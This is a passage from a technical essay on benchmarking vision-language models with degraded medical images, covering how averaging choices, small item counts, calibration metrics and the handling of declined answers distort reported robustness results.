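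| Capability | Degraded items | Share of items (%) | GPT-5 (%) | InternVL3-78B (%) | GPT-5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical understanding | 13,206 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 75.9 | −8.7 |
| Anatomical recognition | 6,216 | 30.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Imaging perception | 530 | 2.6 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 384 | 1.9 | 62.1 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| Treatment reasoning | 148 | 0.7 | 78.8 | 7.7 | 71.1 |
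| Basic science reasoning | 104 | 0.5 | 75.0 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| Macro-average | | | 64.5 | 39.3 | 25.2 |
| Micro-average | 20,588 | 100 | 66.5 | 70.3 | −3.8 |

The macro-average is the sum of a model's six task scores divided by six, which gives 387.0 / 6 = 64.5 for GPT-5 and 235.6 / 6 = 39.3 for InternVL3. The micro-average weights each score by its task's share of the items. Clinical understanding makes up 64.1% of the items, so it contributes 0.641 × 67.2 = 43.1 points to GPT-5's micro-average and 48.7 to InternVL3's, while treatment reasoning contributes 0.6 and 0.1. The micro-averages are within 0.3 points of the overall accuracies that Liu and colleagues publish for the two levels.

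GPT-5 leads in five of the six capabilities but trails in the one that supplies almost two thirds of the items. Disease diagnosis, a single skill, accounts for 12,908 items, or 62.7% of the total. The three reasoning capabilities together have only 636 items, or 3.1%, but make up half of the macro-average. One treatment item counts 89 times as much in that average as one clinical understanding item.

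The same weights explain why the average over capabilities is 36.6% while the average over the five degradation categories is 58.8%. Each degradation category contains questions of every kind, mostly disease diagnosis, so the average over categories stays close to the micro-average. The average over capabilities is lower because small, difficult capabilities count as much as large ones. If every item counts equally, the capability scores give 57.9% and the degradation scores give 58.0%, so the two tables agree.

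The choice of average affects the accuracy drop less than it affects accuracy itself. The drop is 3.0 points averaged over capabilities and 3.6 points averaged over degradation categories. But as a share of clean accuracy, the drop is larger when averaged over capabilities, at about 7.6% compared with 5.8%.

### Which model comes first?

The reversal affects much of the ranking. In the next table, the micro-averages are the published accuracies at L2, and the macro-averages cover the six capabilities at L1 and L2 together.

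| Model | Micro-average (%) | Rank of 40 | Macro-average (%) | Rank of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 68.63 | 1 | 39.3 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 66.14 | 3 | 38.1 | 15 |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 65.40 | 4 | 38.4 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.20 | 5 | 58.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 64.30 | 6 | 64.5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.86 | 26 | 45.1 | 8 |

Commercial models take the first eight places by macro-average but none of the first four by micro-average. A reader could therefore use the same benchmark to argue that open models are far behind commercial ones or that they have overtaken them.

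Liu and colleagues name different leaders in different passages. In one, they call InternVL3-78B the best model at all levels. In another, which compares rankings on simulated and real poor-quality images, they report that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 dominate and DeepSeek-VL2 is always at the bottom. They do not state which average they used for the second ranking, but it fits the macro-average better, since DeepSeek-VL2 has the lowest macro-average of the 40 models but not the lowest micro-average.

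Neither average is inherently the right one. The micro-average depends on how many questions of each kind the source datasets happened to contain, and the macro-average depends on how the designers drew the categories. If they had merged the three kinds of reasoning into one capability, scored as the mean of the three, GPT-5's macro lead would have been 11.6 points instead of 25.2. If they had averaged over the benchmark's 30 fine-grained skills, the two items on choosing a surgical treatment would have counted as much as the 12,908 on disease diagnosis.

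A more useful figure is the mix of questions at which the two models draw level. On the three perception capabilities together, with every item counting equally, InternVL3 leads by 5.4 points. On the three reasoning capabilities, GPT-5 leads by 45.1. If $w$ is the share of reasoning questions, the models are equal when

$$5.4\,(1-w) = 45.1\,w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \approx 0.11$$

GPT-5 is therefore more accurate overall once more than about 11% of the questions require reasoning, assuming the mix within each group stays the same. In MedQ-Deg, 3.1% of the questions require reasoning.

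### How many items are behind each score?

The nine subcategories of anatomical recognition add up to 7,215 items, but the percentages printed beside them fit a total of 6,216. Using 6,216 also brings the total for the six capabilities to 20,588, which matches the breakdown by degradation type. The discrepancy may arise because some questions appear under two body systems.

MedQ-Deg's stated size is 24,894 items, which is 4,306 more than 20,588. The *Benchmark Construction* page on the project's website reports 4,306 clean images, so the clean originals account for the whole difference.

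Each treatment score probably comes from one answer to each of 52 items, even fewer than the 148 listed, though the paper does not confirm this. All 40 published scores are multiples of 1/52, allowing for rounding. For example, GPT-5's 78.8% is 41/52, and InternVL3's 7.7% is 4/52. Scores that covered 148 items, or averaged three runs on 52 items, would fall on other values too. By the same reasoning, the scores for basic science use 56 items, diagnostic reasoning 198 and imaging perception 200. About 500 answers would then determine two thirds of each model's macro-average.

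If the 52 treatment items were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 66% to 88% for GPT-5's score and from 3% to 18% for InternVL3's. Wilson intervals remain reliable for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. A model scoring 50% would have an interval of about 13 points either way. But the items are probably not independent, because one question can appear in six degraded versions. If every question did, the 52 items would come from only about nine questions, and the true intervals would be much wider.

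Chance still cannot explain the reversal. Even on the cautious assumption that six versions of a question carry no more information than one, the standard error is only about 5 points for the 25-point macro gap and about 1.1 points for InternVL3's 4.3-point lead in the micro-average at L2. Each model leads on one average, and more data of the same kind would be unlikely to change that.

### Little left to lose

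Treatment planning has the smallest average accuracy drop, a little under 2 points, so Liu and colleagues call it the most resilient capability. But the 21 open general models had few correct answers to lose, which is known as a floor effect. They average only 10.5% on this task when the images are degraded.

The treatment questions probably come from *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which divides its questions into diagnosis, treatment and basic medicine, matching the three reasoning capabilities. It gives each image question five options, so the open models appear to score below chance on treatment. Random guessing would score 20%, about twice their average.

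One reason could be how Zuo and colleagues selected the questions. They screened them with eight AI models and removed any that one of the weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. They also discarded wrong options that few people had chosen and used language models to write more tempting ones. A weaker model is therefore likely to prefer a particular wrong answer on the remaining questions, and can score below random guessing.

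Another possible cause is the scoring software, which takes the first capital letter in a longer reply. If it works as described, it would read a reply beginning "The answer is C" as T, which is not an option, and mark it wrong. Models may well answer long exam questions in full sentences more often than they do questions about which organ a scan shows. Publishing the share of unreadable replies for each capability would show whether this happened.

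Three open models answered none of the treatment items correctly. On 52 independent five-option questions, random guessing would score zero about once in 100,000 attempts. But if the items are versions of only nine questions and the model gives the same answer to every version, the probability is 0.8⁹, or 13%, so a score of zero could be bad luck.

Dividing the accuracy drop by clean accuracy changes the ranking of the capabilities. The table gives averages over all 40 models, with clean accuracy calculated as degraded accuracy plus the drop.

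| Capability | Clean accuracy (%) | Degraded accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical understanding | 66.7 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 5% |
| Anatomical recognition | 56.6 | 52.1 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Imaging perception | 32.1 | 29.4 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 31.0 | 28.8 | 2.2 | 7% |
| Basic science reasoning | 29.5 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 11% |
| Treatment reasoning | about 21.5 | 19.8 | under 2 | 7–9% |

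Ranking by relative drop makes clinical understanding the most resilient capability, instead of treatment, and basic science the least resilient, instead of anatomy. Correcting for guessing would not fix the treatment result, because most of the models score below the guessing rate before degradation, which makes the formula's denominator negative.

The floor effect does not explain why the nine commercial models also lost less than 2 points on average, since they average 46.8% on treatment, well above guessing. They may depend little on the image. The questions in MedXpertQA include patient histories and test results, and GPT-5.1 scored 44% on the set without any images in the test by Asadi and colleagues. So "resilient" could mean that weak models were already scoring near the guessing rate and that strong models were answering from the text. The sample is also small, so one item out of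 52 is worth 1.9 points, about as much as the whole average drop.

### Losing less everywhere and more overall

An average can also rank two models wrongly when they answer different mixtures of questions. In this invented example, model A loses fewer points than model B on both X-rays and CT.

| | Model A: questions | A: clean (%) | A: degraded (%) | A: drop (points) | Model B: questions | B: clean (%) | B: degraded (%) | B: drop (points) |
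|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 200 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 800 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| CT | 800 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 200 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 72.0 | 63.6 | 8.4 | 1,000 | 78.0 | 73.2 | 4.8 |

Overall, model A loses 8.4 points and model B loses 4.8. Model A looks more fragile because four fifths of its questions were about CT, where both models lose more points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

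If both models answer exactly the same questions, the paradox cannot occur with absolute drops, because both averages use the same weights. It can occur when someone compares drops from two benchmarks or removes refused questions separately for each model. For example, one model might refuse most of the hard CT questions, so its score would come mainly from easy X-ray questions.

Relative drops are less safe because the paradox can occur even when the questions are identical. Suppose there are equal numbers of X-ray and CT questions. Model A has a clean accuracy of 40% on X-rays, with a relative drop of 5%, and 90% on CT, with a relative drop of 20%. Model B has a clean accuracy of 90% on X-rays, with a relative drop of 6%, and 40% on CT, with a relative drop of 22%. Model A has the smaller relative drop in both modalities, but its overall relative drop is 15.4%, compared with 10.9% for model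 B. The overall figure gives more weight to the modality in which a model has the higher clean accuracy, and for model A that is CT, where the relative drops are larger.

### The clean score has to come from the same questions

Averages can also misstate a single model's accuracy drop when the clean and degraded test sets contain different mixes of tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 clean X-ray questions and 50% on 500 clean CT questions, for an average of 65%. Degradation lowers these scores to 78% and 45%. Reviewers then discard 400 of the degraded CT images as unreadable, and the average over the remaining 600 questions is 72.5%. Accuracy seems to have risen by 7.5 points, though it fell in both modalities. If the remaining CT questions are typical, clean accuracy on the same 600 questions would have been 75%, so the real drop is 2.5 points.

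MedQ-Deg is missing some degraded versions of its questions. Applying three types of degradation at two levels to its 4,306 clean items would produce 25,836 degraded items. The benchmark has 20,588, about a fifth fewer, although Liu and colleagues report discarding only about 8.3% of the pairs they generated. Clean questions therefore have fewer than five degraded versions on average instead of six, and the number could vary by modality or task.

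The breakdown by degradation appears to handle this correctly. Each category has its own clean accuracy, and the weighted average of the five is 61.8%, close to the overall figure of 61.5%. The table shows the drops that would have resulted from subtracting every degraded score from the overall figure instead.

| Category | Degraded accuracy (%) | Drop from the category's own clean accuracy (points) | Drop from the overall clean accuracy (points) |
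|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 54.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Motion | 59.8 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Noise | 57.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Resolution and blur | 59.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Intensity | 63.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

With the wrong baseline, changing the brightness or contrast would seem to improve accuracy by 2 points, and motion would rank as the fourth most harmful category instead of the second. Each cell of a results table also needs a matching baseline, so the clean accuracy beside "CT, low dose, L2" must come from the clean versions of the questions in that cell.

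Some benchmarks cannot satisfy this rule. R-Bench, a collection of degraded everyday images, has no clean versions of its images, as Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLEAR*. Researchers can use it to rank models by their accuracy on degraded images, but not to measure how much accuracy the models lost to the degradation.

### Scores in different units

The macro-average in MedQ-Deg combines percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, but MedFM-Robust has three tasks, each with a different kind of score, and the drops differ so much that an average would be meaningless. In captioning, every model lost less than 0.02 on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with a reference caption, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cui and colleagues report this as a loss of less than 7%. In visual grounding, where the model has to draw a box around a named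 structure, MedGemma fell 43.1 points, from 65.4% to 22.3%, and its successor MedGemma-1.5 fell 40.2 points, from 69.2% to 29.0%.

MedGemma also lost 3.1 points in question answering and 0.013 BLEU in captioning. With BLEU converted to a 100-point scale, its three drops average 15.8 points, which is about five times the drop in question answering and just over a third of the drop in grounding.

Part of the contrast comes from how the tasks are scored. If a caption reads "There is a small round opacity in the right lung" and the reference has "left" instead of "right", nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring words. The error barely lowers the BLEU score, though it could matter a great deal to the patient. Cui and colleagues suggest that captioning relies on broad features of the image that survive degradation. That may be true, but BLEU would also stay stable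 if degradation had made a few important words wrong, or if the captions had always been generic.

In grounding, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. For two square boxes 100 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 30 pixels gives 0.54, which counts as correct, and a shift of 36 pixels gives 0.47, which does not. If many of a model's boxes are just above the limit on clean images, a small loss of precision will cause a large drop in accuracy.

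Degradations that move the picture may cause a further problem. When the program rotates, scales or shifts an image, the reference box has to move with it, or the model will lose points for a correct answer. The paper does not mention moving the boxes. Unmoved boxes could not explain the large losses under noise and compression, which leave everything in place.

Cui and colleagues also trained the medical models further for grounding but not for captioning, and they conclude that such training makes models less robust. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the task or the score. The general-purpose models had no extra training and scored between 0% and 10% on grounding with clean images, so they could not have lost 40 points however degraded the images were. Averaging these models with the medical ones would therefore make grounding look less fragile.

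### When both averages agree

The macro- and micro-averages can be equal and still hide large differences. Hao and colleagues tested CLEAR, a model trained to reconstruct details of a degraded picture before answering, on six sets of questions about everyday images. They applied 16 types of degradation at three levels. The table shows the results at the hardest level, averaged over the 16 types.

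| Question set | Questions | Clean score | Degraded score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 218 | 61.19 | 51.97 | 9.22 |
| MMBench | 2,974 | 80.03 | 72.52 | 7.51 |
| MMVP | 300 | 77.00 | 71.33 | 5.67 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 65.86 | 60.67 | 5.19 |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | 76.14 | 72.25 | 3.89 |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 61.43 | 61.05 | 0.38 |

The macro-average of the drops and the average weighted by number of questions are both 5.3 points, but the individual drops range from 0.4 to 9.2 points. The two averages match because the largest drop occurs in the smallest set and the second largest in the largest set, so the effects of the weights happen to cancel out. Their agreement is not evidence that a model is equally robust on all tasks.

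Hao and colleagues attribute the range of score drops to what the questions require. MM-Vet often needs several visual details at once, so losing one can make the answer wrong. RealWorldQA asks mainly about the layout of a scene, which remains recognizable under blur and noise. RealWorldQA's drop of 0.38 points equals about three questions out of 764, and its score rose by 2 points at the mildest degradation level. The scoring also differs, since GPT-4 grades free-form answers in MM-Vet while the other sets use plain accuracy.

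### A better results table

The basic report should be a table with one row for each combination of task, modality and severity level, showing the number of items, the clean accuracy on those items, and the accuracy drop with its interval. The numbers below are invented, and the intervals come from paired comparisons that treat the items as independent.

| Task | Modality | Level | Items | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Drop (points) | 95% interval |
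|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease diagnosis | X-ray | L1 | 800 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 | −0.8 to 3.8 |
| Disease diagnosis | X-ray | L2 | 800 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 to 8.7 |
| Disease diagnosis | CT | L2 | 600 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 to 11.5 |
| Organ recognition | CT | L2 | 400 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Treatment choice | X-ray | L2 | 50 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 1.6 to 26.4 |

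At L2, the micro-average of the drops is 6.0 points and the macro-average over the three tasks is 7.6. Treatment choice has a weight of 2.7% in the micro-average and one third in the macro-average. Both averages belong below the table with their weights, so that readers can see why they differ.

Reports should also include the worst cell, along with its interval. Treatment choice has the largest drop here, but with only 50 items, the true drop could be under 2 points. The evidence for a substantial loss is stronger for disease diagnosis on CT, where even the lower end of the interval is 4.5 points. Benchmark makers could also require a minimum number of items for a cell to count as the worst.

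A full table for MedQ-Deg would have 84 rows, one for each combination of six capabilities, seven modalities and two levels. The 148 treatment items would be spread over 14 of them, or about 11 per row. Merging similar modalities or collecting more questions for the small tasks would put more items in each row. Marking a row as too small to interpret is better than hiding it in an average. Liu and colleagues instead give separate tables for capability and degradation category, and show results for each modality only as charts.

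An overall figure for a hospital should use weights that match the intended use. If a CT department expects 70% of its questions to concern disease and 30% to concern organs, the expected drop on L2 images is 0.7 × 8.0 + 0.3 × 2.0, or 6.2 points. The weights should also cover severity, because averaging L1 and L2 equally assumes that both are equally common and that clean images never occur. If 90% of a department's X-rays are clean, 8% are like L1 and 2% are like L2, the expected loss in disease diagnosis over all X-rays is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 6.0, or 0.24 points. The 6.0-point drop on L2 X-rays is also useful because it describes the risk to a patient whose image is poor.

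### The case for a single score

A long table also has weaknesses. A developer with 84 rows can advertise the favourable ones, and some rows will look alarming or impressive by chance. A single score that everyone agreed on in advance prevents this. Such a score is also more precise because it uses all the items, and it simplifies checking whether a new version of a model is more or less robust. A buyer choosing one system must weigh the tasks against each other anyway, and others can criticize a published formula more easily than an unstated judgment.

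The weights do not affect which model ranks first if one model scores highest on every task. At the hardest level, Hao and colleagues found that CLEAR scored higher than Bagel, the model they built it from, on all six question sets, so any positive weights would put CLEAR first and change only the size of its lead. Its macro-average was 65.0%, compared with 59.6% for Bagel. On MedQ-Deg, GPT-5 and InternVL3-78B each score higher than the other on at least one capability, so a single score needs to be reported with its weights, and preferably with the mix of questions at which the ranking would change.

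## What does accuracy leave out?

Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, even when a table reports it for every task and severity level. Two models with identical rows may get different questions wrong, with one missing tumours and the other raising false alarms. They may also differ in whether they request a better image or guess.

### Changes that cancel out

A small net drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of these changes in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They built Bench-C, a test set of non-medical images, from six existing benchmarks. They degraded the images of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in 19 ways at five levels, then kept 849 varied questions on which three small models changed their answers as the severity changed. Because they selected questions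 this way, answers change more often in Bench-C than they would in an ordinary benchmark. They then tested 13 other models on it.

The table shows the average over all models, types and levels.

| | Right on the degraded image (%) | Wrong on the degraded image (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.91 | 12.04 | 51.95 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.82 | 43.23 | 48.05 |
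| Total | 44.73 | 55.27 | 100 |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including switches from one wrong answer to another, about 23.8% of answers changed, more than three times the net drop.

The size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to how many answers change. Falcon2 had the smallest drop of the 13 models, 4.0 points, but changed 26.3% of its answers. mPLUG-Owl3 dropped 4.9 points but changed only 20.0%. A user who sent a clean and a grainy copy of the same picture would therefore get contradictory answers more often from Falcon2 than from mPLUG-Owl3.

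Many of the corrections are probably luck. When a model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about 41% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three remaining options. Sui and colleagues also found that stronger degradation turned more right answers wrong and more wrong answers right. They interpret the increase in corrections as instability, which seems correct, since an answer that starts out wrong can only stay wrong or improve.

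They also report that mild degradation can raise accuracy while the probabilities models assign to their answers get worse. Their published averages don't show this gain because they combine all five degradation levels. On average, every model lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points.

### The same answer with less support

A model can also keep its answer and become less sure of it. To measure this, Sui and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options before and after degradation. They first calculate the mismatch between confidence and correctness,

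$$C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - p_{\max}\right|$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen option and $\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer held with 90% probability has a mismatch of 0.10, and a wrong one held with 90% has 0.90. The second ingredient is $S$, the entropy of the probabilities, which runs from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (all options equal). The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the changes in both:

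$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first product adds an extra penalty when a model's mismatch grows while its probabilities become more concentrated. The second reduces the credit for an improvement when the probabilities also become more spread out.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.90 on the clean image and 0.55 on the blurred one. Accuracy is unchanged, but the score is −0.35. If the model instead goes from a right answer at 0.60 to a wrong one at 0.90, the mismatch rises by 0.50. If entropy also falls by 0.47, the score is −0.50 − 0.50 × 0.47, or about −0.74.

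On Bench-C, the score adds less to plain accuracy than its design suggests. It averaged −0.080, and about four fifths of that came from answers that changed between right and wrong, which accuracy already counts. Answers that stayed right lost an average of 1.9 percentage points of probability. Ranking the 13 models by this score instead of by accuracy drop moves no model more than two places. The score is more useful for finding individual questions that a model is close to getting wrong.

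Some models' probabilities are not available, but repeatedly sampling their answers can substitute for them. On 100 questions with one type of degradation, the score for Qwen3-VL-Plus was −0.036 when calculated from sampled answers and −0.037 when calculated from its actual probabilities.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, looked further inside the model, at the lists of numbers it uses to encode the image and the question. They shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated everyday images, or pasted text onto them, but did not lower the image quality. In their main test, of a small Qwen3-VL model, shifting the image turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. A single change to an image altered the answer in 7.9% of trials, but 37.6% of the images had at least one change that altered the answer. The second figure depends on how many changes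 the researchers tried.

Sometimes the encoding moved a long way but the answer stayed the same. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction, was about 0.99 after a shift or crop and 0.866 after pasted text. In the smallest model, the movement under pasted text approached the typical distance between two unrelated images. Wani and colleagues conclude that an unchanged answer can hide instability. However, pasted text is new content that a model has to encode, so a large movement is not in itself a fault. A stronger test would check whether the answers whose encodings moved most at one severity level are the first to fail at the next.

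### Missed disease and false alarms

When Cheng and colleagues added weak noise to brain MRI images, BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 0.770 to 0.801, but its sensitivity fell from 0.950 to 0.782. Half of the 200 images showed a tumour, so missed tumours rose from 5 to about 22, while false alarms fell from about 41 to 18. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would list this as a small improvement.

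By contrast, the Claude models detected more of the diseased cases on chest X-rays with weak artefacts, but their overall accuracy fell. The number of normal cases they misclassified as diseased must therefore have risen by more than the number of diseased cases they detected.

These shifts matter more outside the benchmark, where usually far fewer than half of patients have the disease. The invented example below shows two ways the same model could lose 5 points of accuracy on a balanced test. The last three columns apply the same error rates to 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

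| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy, half diseased (%) | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy, 5% diseased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 70 | 60 | 65 | 15 | 380 | 60.5 |
| Degraded, more "diseased" answers | 80 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 570 | 42.0 |
| Degraded, more "normal" answers | 50 | 70 | 60 | 25 | 285 | 69.0 |

In the last row, accuracy among the 1,000 patients has risen by 8.5 points, but the model misses two thirds more cases. Missed cases can delay treatment, and false alarms lead to further tests and worry. How to weigh these errors depends on the disease, so a benchmark should report sensitivity and specificity separately at every severity level. For questions with several possible diseases, it can instead report a table of which answers replaced which.

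Accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the explanation that comes with an answer. Cheng and colleagues found that MedGemma's reasoning sometimes contradicted its own conclusion, for example by describing an abnormality and then calling the image normal. On chest X-rays, with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, this happened in 20.4% of replies about the original images and 42.7% of replies about images with weak motion artefacts. In these cases, a doctor who read the reasoning would reach a different diagnosis from a program that read only the last word.

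### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

If a model became less confident as its images got worse, a doctor would at least have a warning. Liu and colleagues tested this in MedQ-Deg by asking each question ten times and measuring how well the ten answers agreed. For a question with $K$ options,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the ten votes. With four options, ten identical answers give an agreement of 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.77 and a 5–5 split gives 0.50. The calibration shift is the average agreement minus the accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence.

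The paper reports that the shift was positive for all 40 models at every level and grew from the clean images to L2. It calls this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, and describes models as becoming more overconfident as their abilities decline.

The formula produces much of this result by itself. The growth in the shift has two parts:

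$$\text{growth in shift} = (\text{agreement}_{L2} - \text{agreement}_{L0}) + (A_{L0} - A_{L2})$$

The second part is the accuracy drop, which averaged 5.8 points. If agreement stays constant, the shift rises by that amount even though no model has become more confident. The finding therefore shows only that agreement fell by less than accuracy, if it fell at all. The shift values appear in a chart, not a table, so readers cannot easily separate the two parts.

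Constant agreement would still be a fault, because a well-calibrated model should become less certain as it makes more mistakes. A small change in the answers would also have cancelled the effect. If a quarter of the four-option questions had gone from ten identical answers to a 9–1 split, average agreement would have fallen by 5.9 points. The models' answers evidently stayed about as consistent as before.

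The same arithmetic also weakens the claim that weaker models are more overconfident. At L2, InternVL3-78B scored 68.63% and the smallest ShowO2 model scored 39.35%. If their agreement were equal, their calibration shifts would differ by 29.3 points solely because of this accuracy gap. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of confidence when the prompt allows only a letter as the answer. A model that answered A to every blurred image would have perfect agreement even if it could not recognize anything in the images.

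A better test is whether a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Hao and Floresca tested MedGemma this way, using the probabilities of the option letters. At the breaking step, the model was mostly less confident in its wrong answers, though not for retinal photographs with noise. For blurred skin photographs, 26% of the wrong answers at that step still met their criterion for a confident answer. Over the whole range from that step to the last one before the black image, the share was 78.5%. This is more direct evidence of growing overconfidence than the calibration shift, but it covers only one model and one kind of image.

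### Saying that the image is unreadable

A model should say so when it is given an image that nobody could interpret. Cheng and colleagues counted how often models did this at their strong level of degradation. The average rates were 0.194 for brain MRI, 0.128 for OCT and 0.115 for chest X-rays. These averages include strongly rotated images, which may still be readable, so the rates for unreadable images are probably somewhat higher.

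Individual results varied widely. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82.5% of the brain MRI images with strong motion, the October version 62.9%, and GPT-4o 23.0%. On OCT images with a strong bias field, MedGemma flagged 69.0% and the June version of Claude 47.1%.

How often a bad image is flagged can depend more on the prompt than on the model. The October version flagged 0.629 of the MRI images with strong noise when the prompt left the form of the reply open, but 0.051 when the prompt demanded only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". The paper gives the same 0.629 for strong motion, so one of the two labels may be wrong. A model given the second prompt could report a bad image only by disobeying the instruction. The letter-only prompt in MedQ-Deg has the same limitation.

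A detection rate also needs to be reported with the false alarm rate on clean images, since a model that called every image unreadable would score 100% on detection. Cheng and colleagues define three metrics, none of which measures false alarms.

Their scoring also treats cautious models inconsistently. A reply that the image is too poor counts as an error at the weak level and a success at the strong one, so a cautious model loses points on images just below the boundary between the two levels and gains them on images just above it. They also score refusals as errors, but acknowledge that refusing may be responsible behaviour and that this scoring may underestimate some models.

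Suppose model A answers all of 1,000 questions about degraded images and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Model B declines 350 of them and gets 560 right and 90 wrong. Model A has the higher accuracy, 60% against 56%, but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately would show the difference.

If a benchmark needs a single score, it can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

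$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Ordinary accuracy sets $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so guessing is worthwhile however poor the image is. With $c = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct, and with $c = 4$, only if it is more than 80% likely. The penalty can be low if a radiologist checks every case, but should be high if nobody does.

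### Answering past the breaking step

Hao and Floresca measured how often MedGemma still answered, instead of declining, at the breaking step. The rates ranged from 16% to 100%. The table's fourth and fifth columns divide the answers into right and wrong, and the last two show the answer rate under other definitions of the breaking step.

| Images | Degradation | Still answering (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Still answering, if all correct answers count (%) | Still answering, with the unbalanced reference (%) |
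|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | noise | 64.8 | 27.0 | 37.9 | 43.8 | 85.2 |
| APTOS | blur | 16.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 71.9 |
| HAM10000 | noise | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| HAM10000 | blur | 100.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| VQA-RAD | noise | 84.4 | 67.2 | 17.2 | 78.9 | 93.8 |
| VQA-RAD | blur | 86.7 | 67.2 | 19.5 | 71.1 | 86.7 |

The term "mirage" covers continued answering, whether or not the answer is right. This is too harsh for VQA-RAD, where about four fifths of the answers MedGemma still gave under noise were correct. The results on skin photographs (HAM10000) are more worrying, because MedGemma answered every question and got almost two thirds wrong.

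The low figure for blurred retinal photographs (APTOS) depends heavily on the reference limit. The last column uses the limit from before the researchers balanced the classes. That limit is higher, so accuracy falls below it two steps earlier, when the photographs are less blurred and MedGemma still answers 71.9% of the questions. Nearly all the skin results stay close to 100% under every definition.

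MedGemma often passed through a stretch of wrong answers before it began to decline. With noise on the retinal photographs, 158 of 256 items went from right to wrong and only then to declining, while 86 skipped the wrong answers. Blur was kinder, with 74 and 133. (Right answers held with less than half of the probability count as declining here.)

Declining also depended less on the image than these figures suggest. On blurred retinal photographs at the original breaking step, MedGemma still answered 16.0% of questions when the option to decline was listed last, 83.2% when it was first and 8.6% when it was in the middle. With a black image, it declined every retinal question in the original order but none in the other two. If it had been declining because the image was useless, it would have declined in all three orders.

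### Can models judge image quality?

Cheng and colleagues recommend a separate quality check before the diagnosis, which might help if models seldom mention that an image is poor. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* suggests that current open models would be unreliable for this check. In that study, 16 of them rated images from MediMeta-C on a scale from 1 to 5. On the same clean images, the average rating ranged from 1.52 for a LLaVA model to 3.99 for the larger MedGemma. A rule such as "reject anything below 3" would therefore have to be set separately for each model.

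Ratings from related models mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.83 within three families. LLaVA-Med's ratings were almost unrelated to those of the other models, with an average correlation of −0.05.

The ratings also changed in response to text unrelated to visible image quality. When the prompt stated that a clean image came from a world-class institution, ratings rose by an average of 17.2%. When it mentioned an old device, they fell by 14.7%, about 70% of the effect of pixelating the image. Both MedGemma models lowered their ratings by almost 38% for the old device. The larger one also responded most to real damage, lowering its ratings by 67.7% for pixelated retinal photographs, so sensitivity to degradation does not protect a model from misleading text. The models were given the image itself, which had not changed. A person without a clear view of the image might reasonably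 take the device's age into account, since old equipment often produces worse images.

The study has no expert ratings for comparison, so it cannot show which scores were right. Rating an image's quality also differs from judging whether a question about it is answerable, because an image can look poor and still show a fracture clearly.

### Where in the model does the failure start?

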